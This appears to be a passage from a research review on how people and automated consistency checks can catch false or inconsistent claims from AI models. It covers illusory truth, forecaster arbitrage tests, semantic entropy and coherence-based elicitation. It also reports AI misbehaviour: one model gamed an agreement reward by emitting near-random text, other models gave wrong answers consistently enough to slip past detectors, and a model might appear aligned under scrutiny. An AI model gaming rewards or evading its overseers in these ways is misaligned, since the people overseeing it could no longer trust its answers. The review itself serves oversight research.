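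Participants first gave their opinion on each issue, then judged each claim true or false as quickly as they could. The participants were 73 university students in the first experiment, 50 people from an online panel in the second, and 226 people from the same panel in the fourth. The table gives their misses (false claims accepted) and false alarms (true claims rejected).

| Experiment | False claims accepted: fit belief | False claims accepted: oppose belief | True claims rejected: fit belief | True claims rejected: oppose belief |
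|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (73 people) | 56% | 37% | 14% | 42% |
| Second (50 people) | 60% | 29% | 14% | 41% |
| Fourth (226 people) | 47% | 31% | 20% | 38% |

People also took longer to judge claims correctly when the facts went against their opinion. In the first experiment, they took an estimated 31 milliseconds more per word to accept a true claim that opposed their beliefs than one that fit them. They took 46 milliseconds more per word to reject a false claim that fit their beliefs than one that opposed them. For a claim of average length, 14 words, each difference adds up to roughly half a second. The differences were similar in the second experiment and about half as large in the fourth.

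Despite these errors, people could still tell true claims from false ones when a claim suited them. In the fourth experiment they accepted 80 percent of the true claims that fit their beliefs and 47 percent of the false ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. For claims that opposed their beliefs, the gap was 31 points. Belief mostly made people more likely to say "true", whether the claim was true or false. By Bayes' rule, a reader's rejection is therefore stronger evidence that a claim is false when the claim fits the reader's beliefs. It multiplies the odds that the claim is false by about 2.7, compared with about 1.8 when the claim opposes those beliefs.

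The third experiment, with 84 people, used a version of the epistemic Stroop task in which participants pressed "yes" if the last word of a claim was blue. They were 50 milliseconds slower to press "yes" after false claims than after true ones, and 26 milliseconds slower after claims that opposed their beliefs than after claims that fit. False claims slowed them by about 63 milliseconds compared with true ones when the claims opposed their beliefs, but made no detectable difference when the claims fit. Abendroth and Richter take this to mean that the automatic check treats claims that fit people's beliefs as true, whether or not they are.

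That may be too strong. The fourth experiment found the same pattern, but in both cases the result was only just statistically significant, and in the larger sample opposing claims did not by themselves slow "yes" answers. If the pattern is real, slower, deliberate judgment must catch something that the automatic check misses, since people who were asked outright rejected many false claims that suited them.

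The participants may not have known the facts, so for the fourth experiment Abendroth and Richter wrote a multiple-choice question to test the relevant knowledge for each of 40 claims. One false claim was that a vegan diet is healthy for children because the calcium in animal products harms them. For that claim, participants had to choose what children need calcium for. On average, they answered 30 of the 40 questions correctly, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. They answered the questions before judging the claims, so the facts should have been fresh in their minds.

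Knowing the relevant fact cut the odds of an error by about a quarter. Belief had a larger effect in the same statistical model, where the odds of accepting a false claim were about 2.5 times as high when it fit a person's beliefs as when it opposed them. The model assumed that knowledge helped equally with every kind of claim, so it cannot show whether people who knew a particular fact were less swayed by their opinion on that issue.

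### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", including many who know that the Ark was Noah's. In the first study of this Moses illusion, in 1981, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. People who had the relevant knowledge still answered wrongly 52.3 percent of the time. In a second study, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the wrong name came at the start, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The error rate fell to 26.5 percent, but both the task and the word order had changed, so it is unclear which helped. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon instead of Moses.

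Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people answer distorted questions only because they are being polite to the questioner or not trying very hard. They wrote 40 questions and gave each participant half of them in a distorted form, with "can't say" always among the options. In the first experiment, 98 students still gave the answer to the undistorted version for 49 percent of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39 percent of the distorted questions and 11 percent of the sound ones. In the second experiment, 200 people online also took a quiz at the end that asked directly for the facts the distortions had replaced, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. The error rate was 52 percent on questions where the person knew the fact, compared with 54 percent overall.

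Offering students money for correct answers barely helped. In two further experiments, with about 300 students each, some participants won 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, so they could earn up to 12 euros. Across both experiments, these students gave 7.8 Moses answers out of 20, compared with 8.9 among students who were not playing for money. The difference was significant in only one of the experiments. The paid students skipped more questions but did not get more right.

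The results fit an explanation that psychologists call partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember and answer it if enough of it matches, and Moses is close enough to Noah. In the same way, a reader who knows who co-wrote one of Ellery's books could still accept a citation that gives the real title with the wrong co-author. The invented title *Tenants and Their Courts* was a different kind of error, because nothing in the reader's memory contradicted it.

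### Repetition

People also judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* describes the first demonstration, in which participants rated trivia statements over several sessions and gave higher ratings to repeated ones, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

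Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a false statement made people rate it as truer even when they knew better. Researchers had assumed that this could not happen. The study used statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and a later quiz to find out what each participant knew. The paper calls the effect "knowledge neglect", meaning that people have the knowledge stored but do not rely on it.

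Later work has extended the result. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, list studies that found the effect with highly implausible statements and after delays of up to a month. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions. The effect has also been found on a contested subject, in the 2024 paper *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*.

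Most of this research uses statements whose truth the participants are unlikely to know, as *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* explains, so little of the evidence is about known falsehoods. The effect is also a difference in ratings, so someone may rate the statement about the Atlantic a little higher the second time and still think it false.

Repetition is a problem for overseers because a source can repeat a claim effortlessly. When an AI makes the same claim in its introduction, argument and summary, the claim will probably seem more plausible to the reader by the end, even though the repetition adds no evidence.

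### Judging the source and judging the content

Sperber and colleagues argue that people can rely on each other's word as much as they do, despite the risk of being misled, because they have a set of mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation, called epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but keep a low-level watch on where everyone is going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Sperber and colleagues think Gilbert's view leaves a gap, because people who examine a claim only when something seems wrong must already have been watching for signs of trouble.

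Part of this vigilance concerns the source. A good informant has to be competent, which means having true information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Both can vary with the subject and the situation. In one example, Joan is reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking this takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In one study, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. Even trained professionals find it hard to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour.

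The other part concerns the content and works much like the check that Richter and colleagues describe. To understand a sentence, a reader has to draw on some related beliefs, and these can reveal a conflict. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so the two claims conflict. You reject what Lucy said if you trust her less than your own belief, and correct your belief if you trust her more. If you are confident of both, you have to stop and think.

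Sperber and colleagues say this check is imperfect but takes little effort, because it uses only the few beliefs that come up in understanding a claim. That would explain why someone can know the story of Noah and still not notice when Moses is named in his place. Sperber and one of those colleagues, Hugo Mercier, have argued that people reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. A speaker can get a doubted claim past the check by pointing to something the listener already accepts and showing that the claim follows from it. In their example, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may now find the girlfriend plausible, although Steve could be going there for work.

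The same method could help an honest AI persuade readers of a surprising truth or a dishonest one persuade them of a falsehood. The theory predicts that people will judge such arguments fairly well, but that speakers will look mostly for reasons that support their own side. A reader with only one source would then have to find the opposing reasons alone.

### From single sentences to AI answers

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) applies epistemic vigilance to people who use AI. AI systems write fluent, confident prose whether or not they are right, so readers lose many of the cues they would use to judge a human source and must rely more on checking the content. Kubsch also distinguishes between whether the automatic check detects a problem and whether the reader acts on it. The Stroop experiments measure only the first. A delay of 149 milliseconds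 shows that the check detected a problem, but not that the reader would have stopped to look the claim up. Kubsch's argument is theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how readily people act on such doubts when an AI is confidently wrong.

Unlike most overseers, the participants also had only seconds to answer and could not look anything up, which probably made them worse at the task. But many of them knew they were judging truth, and about half of what they judged was false or distorted, whereas someone reading an AI's answer for information has had no such warning.

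The length of an AI's answer also matters. Suppose an answer contains 30 claims, one of them false, and a reader flags claims at the rates in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment. The reader would have a 39 percent chance of catching the false claim and would also flag about three true ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. Those rates come from trivia questions and may not apply to AI answers. Researchers have since tested people on real AI answers, and Carro and colleagues tested judges who came to AI debates with false beliefs.

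A little evidence comes from longer texts. Abendroth and Richter describe an earlier study by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts. Afterwards, some gave the stories' wrong answers to questions they had previously got right. Van Moort and colleagues measured how long people took to read sentences in short historical passages. Readers slowed down at sentences that contradicted history, but sentences that contradicted an earlier part of the passage slowed them only if they were also historically false.

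## Testing whether a model's answers agree with one another

Readers often miss contradictions within a text, but an overseer can look for them by asking a model several related questions and comparing the answers. The overseer only needs to know a rule that the right answers must obey, not the answers themselves. In the earlier World Cup example, the rule was that Argentina can't be more likely to win the tournament than to get through the group stage.

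Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. Under each rule, if questions are related in a way that a person can verify, their correct answers must also be related in a specified way. The tester looks for questions that meet the rule's condition but for which the model's answers break the rule. A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, so an overseer who rejects them all may reject some that are right. A model can also pass only because the tester didn't ask the questions it would have answered inconsistently.

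### Chess positions that deserve the same rating

People can see which program won a chess game, but they usually can't tell whether a program was right to rate a position 0.4 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). But the rules of chess imply that some positions should have the same rating. If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn swaps too, the player to move has the same chances. Rotating the board doesn't change those chances either, if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. A rating is also meant to be the expected result if both sides play their best, so playing the program's recommended move should barely change the rating.

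Fluri and colleagues applied these rules to Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
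| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large discrepancies are rare, but 0.09 percent of 200,000 positions is 180, each with an error that a beginner could recognise. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to zero, because the rook move allowed White to checkmate.

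Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to make the discrepancies larger found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence about how badly a model can fail on others.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

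Nobody can yet know the right answer to a question about 2035, so forecasting is another natural use for such rules. Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 forecasting questions, most of them from an existing collection, with 1,220 variants in all. They put these to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of 2023. They used four checks:

- **Negation:** the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 percent.
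- **Paraphrase:** rewording a question should not change the forecast.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the world record for the 100 metres.
- **Bayes' rule:** the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, since both are the chance that A and B happen together.

The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results when GPT-4 was prompted to write the opposite question first and answer the two together.

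| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The violation rates for Bayes' rule look worse than they are because the score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. Chance variation in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases.

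The special prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's failures on negation but did not help with the other two checks. Fluri and colleagues take this as a small piece of evidence that making a model pass one check doesn't make it consistent in general.

In law, people may disagree about the right answer even in hindsight. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Its verdicts hardly changed when they reworded a random fact in the case. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

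They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail at first but granted it after they made the record worse. This rate is lower than for the forecasts, probably because each case contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them, though a rule can be applied consistently and still be bad.

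### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Fluri and colleagues scored each check differently, so it is hard to tell whether a failure on paraphrases is worse than one on negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts all the checks on one scale by measuring how much money someone could make by betting against the forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60 percent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If the forecaster will trade at those odds, someone can sell it a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents apiece. Each ticket pays $1 if its candidate wins, so the seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the person who places it is an arbitrageur.

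At fixed prices the arbitrageur could repeat the trick forever, so the total profit would not measure anything. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. Someone who moves the price of a true outcome from p to q earns log q − log p dollars, using natural logarithms. The arbitrageur's best plan is to move both candidates to 50 percent:

- In the winner's market, the price of the true outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which loses 18.2 cents.
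- In the loser's market, the true outcome is that this candidate loses. Its price rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which earns 22.3 cents.

The guaranteed profit is 4.1 cents. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches one cent, about what forecasts of 50 and 60 percent would yield. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also add up to ten points away from 100, but they yield almost six cents.

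They also tested whether inconsistent forecasters are inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasters were built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They left out any forecaster that scored worse than 0.25.

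The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score for some of the ten checks. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of one event given another | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance that both of two events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
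| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance that at least one of two events happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of this. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better on both sets of questions, but it was the best of ten checks on a small number of forecasters, so its correlation of 0.92 is probably an overestimate. These correlations are also calculated across forecasters, so an overseer can't use them to tell which of one forecaster's answers to distrust.

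### Newer models

Later models still give answers that disagree with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 of these models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next day, such as a small gain or any loss. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.

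In their version of the measure, prices stay fixed but the arbitrageur can stake only one dollar in total. The forecaster who gives two candidates 60 percent each would lose 10 cents. The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 0.2 cents on average. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 20 cents, as much as a forecaster would lose by giving each candidate 70 percent.

The more consistent models were again more accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The real returns may have been in some models' training data, which could have inflated the correlation, because a model that had memorized them would be both accurate and consistent.

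Consistency also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit tenfold, and a relevant news headline increased it considerably, so a model with more information can be less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

Models look more consistent on easy checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rated most models excellent on two such checks, which tested whether a model gives bitcoin at $220,000 no better odds than bitcoin at $200,000 and whether its odds for rival teams allow for only one winner.

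Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve the forecasts of GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite or a stricter version. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and a smaller model then read the group's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised them together. The researchers had trained this smaller model on past questions, rewarding both accuracy and consistency, and they tested the method on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026.

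| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of rules about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one made them slightly more accurate and the other less accurate. There are many ways to remove a contradiction, and most don't identify which forecast was wrong. Reasoning helped the trained model do that. Without reasoning, the model improved the Brier score by only 2.7 percent.

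### Claims that conflict only as a group

Most of these checks compare two or three answers at a time. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that this isn't enough, because a set of claims can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Suppose a report contains the claims that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Cara, and Cara is older than Ann. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. In the worst case, the conflict involves every claim in the set, and changing any one of them would remove the conflict.

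Checking every group of claims in a long answer would take far too long. He and colleagues instead have a language model judge whether a set of claims is consistent and, if it isn't, keep splitting it to find a smallest group of conflicting claims. Their program then deletes the fewest claims it can to remove all the conflicts it has found. This kept many more valid claims than asking a model to clean up the whole set at once. But the smallest deletion is not always the right one. If two documents repeat a wrong date and a third gives the correct one, deleting the correct date restores consistency by removing only one claim.

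### Asking the same question many times

The simplest check is to repeat the question. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and those answers should vary more when the model has not learned the fact. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues built in 2023, compares an answer with further answers to the same prompt and treats disagreement as a warning. It needs no access to the model's internals and no outside source of facts.

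Two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy, a measure Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, accounts for this by grouping the answers by meaning. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up.

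In *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the field, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish repeating a question from rewording it. They warn that repeating a question with a lot of randomness can exaggerate inconsistency, because it forces the model to use words it would not normally use. Rewording can expose answers that depend on the phrasing, which repetition can't do. They also note that a model may be internally consistent but factually wrong, and recent work has measured how often this happens.

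### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model makes it every time. They took the model's most likely answer to a question and 15 randomly sampled ones, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing.

They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

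Semantic entropy was poor at detecting self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

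This follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, so it looks at least as safe as any right answer, and safer than right answers whose wording or meaning varies a little. Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on these errors, though the drop was smaller. The best was a small classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity, which scored between 0.75 and 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of question.

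A second model helped more. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Answers from these two models are therefore more independent than two answers from one model, at least on factual questions. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal activity improved detection in every case Tan and colleagues tested.

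Later models reason at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also changes their errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared how two Qwen3 models answered with reasoning turned on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode.

Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. If a model gave five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two "15", four of the ten possible pairs would match, for a score of 0.4. Reasoning raised this score in all ten combinations of model and problem set, typically by about 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

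But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model got right less than half the time, from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting, which means asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. On the main set of mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. An overseer who sees a reasoning model give the same answer repeatedly should therefore expect it to be right more often than an older model, but should not expect its remaining errors to show up as disagreement between its answers.

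Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor guide to their accuracy on hard questions. Althoubi describes a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When more than 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. That figure is approximate because it comes from runs that students submitted for a course, without a record of the exact model version. The questions were multiple-choice, and shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the agreement came from models favouring a position in the list.

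### Searching for the answers that fit together best

Consistency can be used to find answers as well as to test those a model has already given. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find them from a model's internal activity. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small classifier to give each statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, without leaving both near 50 percent. The training uses no labels for which statements are true. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, which fits this pattern, so the researchers hoped the classifier would learn to pick out the true one.

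Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other properties have the same pattern. For example, people who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation. A classifier that detected whether most people believe a statement would therefore pass the test perfectly, but it would be useless for exposing a human simulator, which reports what people would think.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by adding a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a set of claims as true or false so that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. A pretrained model is one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. The score for a set of labels is

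α × (how predictable the labels are) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. Predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the rest.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels "false, true, false, true" and "true, false, true, false" are both free of contradiction, so logic alone can't distinguish them. The model can still pick the first set, because what it has learned about the word "harmless" makes those labels easier to predict.

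There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight claims.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the claims involved and keep the one with the best score.
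4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced. The table compares its accuracy with that of contrast-consistent search and of the same model trained on existing labels, which were correct answers in the first two rows and one person's judgment per example in the third.

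| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot correct solutions to school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spot true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The second row bears on the worry about popular belief because its questions are about things many people get wrong. The labels still matched the truth, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen some of the test answers in its training text. In another experiment, the method judged which of two blog posts was written by a man and was right 80 percent of the time. Five human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, so the method was not just reproducing their judgments.

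The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to produce the preference data for a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. When another AI model scored the results, this version did as well on average as one trained on high-quality human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

Despite the method's name, most of its success comes from predictability. Removing the rule against contradictions made the results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions, but the rule was essential on the comparisons of replies, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

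The method also finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and tested whether the method could pick the poem this reader would prefer from each pair. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The worry for an overseer is that another concept, such as what an expert would be expected to say, may stand out more than truth, so the method could give wrong answers on questions where experts are wrong.

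### A theory of why coherence can work

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a model can become more accurate without new information because the information was already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, with each answer's probability conditioned on the answers before it.

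The most coherent set of answers does not always contain the most likely answer to each question. In one example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 35 percent put mustard on burgers, and half of those have ketchup with their fries. Mustard is therefore a better guess than mayonnaise for burgers alone, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30 percent against 17.5 percent for mustard and ketchup.

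Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is about learning from a limited number of correct answers while penalising sets of answers to which the model assigns low probability. The penalty protects against answers that fit the known examples by luck. Under the theorem, a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process.

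The paper notes that its guarantee covers the worst case, and that another method could do better on typical problems. The theorem also assumes some correct answers to learn from. The paper conjectures that coherence works without any, but gives only an informal argument for this. The theory also gives no reason to expect coherence to correct a falsehood repeated consistently throughout the training text.

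One experiment by Qiu and colleagues is close to the overseer's problem. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related, difficult mathematics problems, either honestly or with instructions to be "incorrect but convincing". The overseer was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which could not have solved the problems itself. It gave the deceptive solutions a higher probability when it read each one alone, but the honest solutions gained more probability from being read together. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 was deceiving on instruction and had not been trained to make its false solutions consistent with one another.

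In another experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent after 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 46 percent, which suggests that revision can go too far. Picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the peak, but in early trials the model had also sometimes settled on answers that were highly coherent and mostly wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original model, without showing it the revised ones.

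### When the check becomes the reward

Developers can also reward a model directly for giving consistent answers. They ask the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every response that matches it. The method needs no answer key, so it is attractive for problems whose answers nobody can check.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100 percent, whether or not that answer is right. Before training, the split between the two answers would have warned an overseer who asked the question 20 times, but after training the overseer would see the same wrong answer every time.

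Keeping the model's answers varied only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that methods that treat all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but can't overturn a wrong majority because they don't change how the answers rank by probability.

With enough training, a model rewarded for agreement among its answers can stop answering the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy peaked and then collapsed just as the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, and it received the maximum reward because its answers agreed perfectly.

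Logical checks are harder to pass than simple repetition, but a model can also pass them without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance passes their checks for negation and paraphrase. They also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the arbitrage profit. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

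Training a model for accuracy seems to work better than training it for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers rewarded a model for forecasts that came true. Its arbitrage violations also fell, although the researchers had not trained it to be consistent. This would explain why consistency and accuracy are correlated in models that haven't been trained on consistency checks, and why training on those checks can break the correlation. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on both, but its reward included the real outcomes of past questions. Developers have no such outcomes for questions that can never be settled.

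*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty. A model might become consistent by following a policy of appearing aligned under scrutiny, and understanding its own behaviour well could help it anticipate oversight. The paper still predicts that consistent models will, on balance, be easier to oversee because they can describe their own behaviour more reliably.

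To keep the checks useful during training, Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI choose them, though they have not tested this. The second AI would look for related questions on which it predicts the first model will contradict itself, so the first model could not learn to pass a fixed list.

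## Questioning a model about its own claim

A tester can write most consistency checks in advance, but in cross-examination the questioner hears the claim first and chooses questions to suit it. Lawyers and police officers questioned human witnesses this way long before anyone tried it with AI systems, and psychologists have measured how well it works.

### Human witnesses

People are poor at telling whether a speaker is lying. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, cite an analysis of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 people judged statements and were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) reviews methods that rely on what people say and recommends only one for police interviews, strategic use of evidence.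 In this method, an interviewer who already has independent evidence asks for a free account first, then reveals the evidence late and gradually.

*Verbal Lie Detection* (2022) describes a suspect who was filmed collecting a package at a railway station. The interviewer first mentions only that the police have information about a recent visit to the station, and describes the footage later. A guilty suspect has often already omitted or denied the visit, and must now change the story. In experiments, guilty participants contradicted the evidence far more often when the interviewer revealed it this way. Innocent participants sometimes contradicted it too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

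Contradictions between a person's own statements are a weaker sign. Liars often prepare a story and repeat it, and *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016) reports that earlier studies of repeated interviews found them no less consistent than truth-tellers. Honest people also remember different things on different days. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (2023) describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details they gave both times were accurate 95 percent of the time, details they gave only the first time 93 percent, and details they added the second time 87 percent. Only contradictory details were unreliable, at 49 percent, because at most one of two contradictory details can be right.

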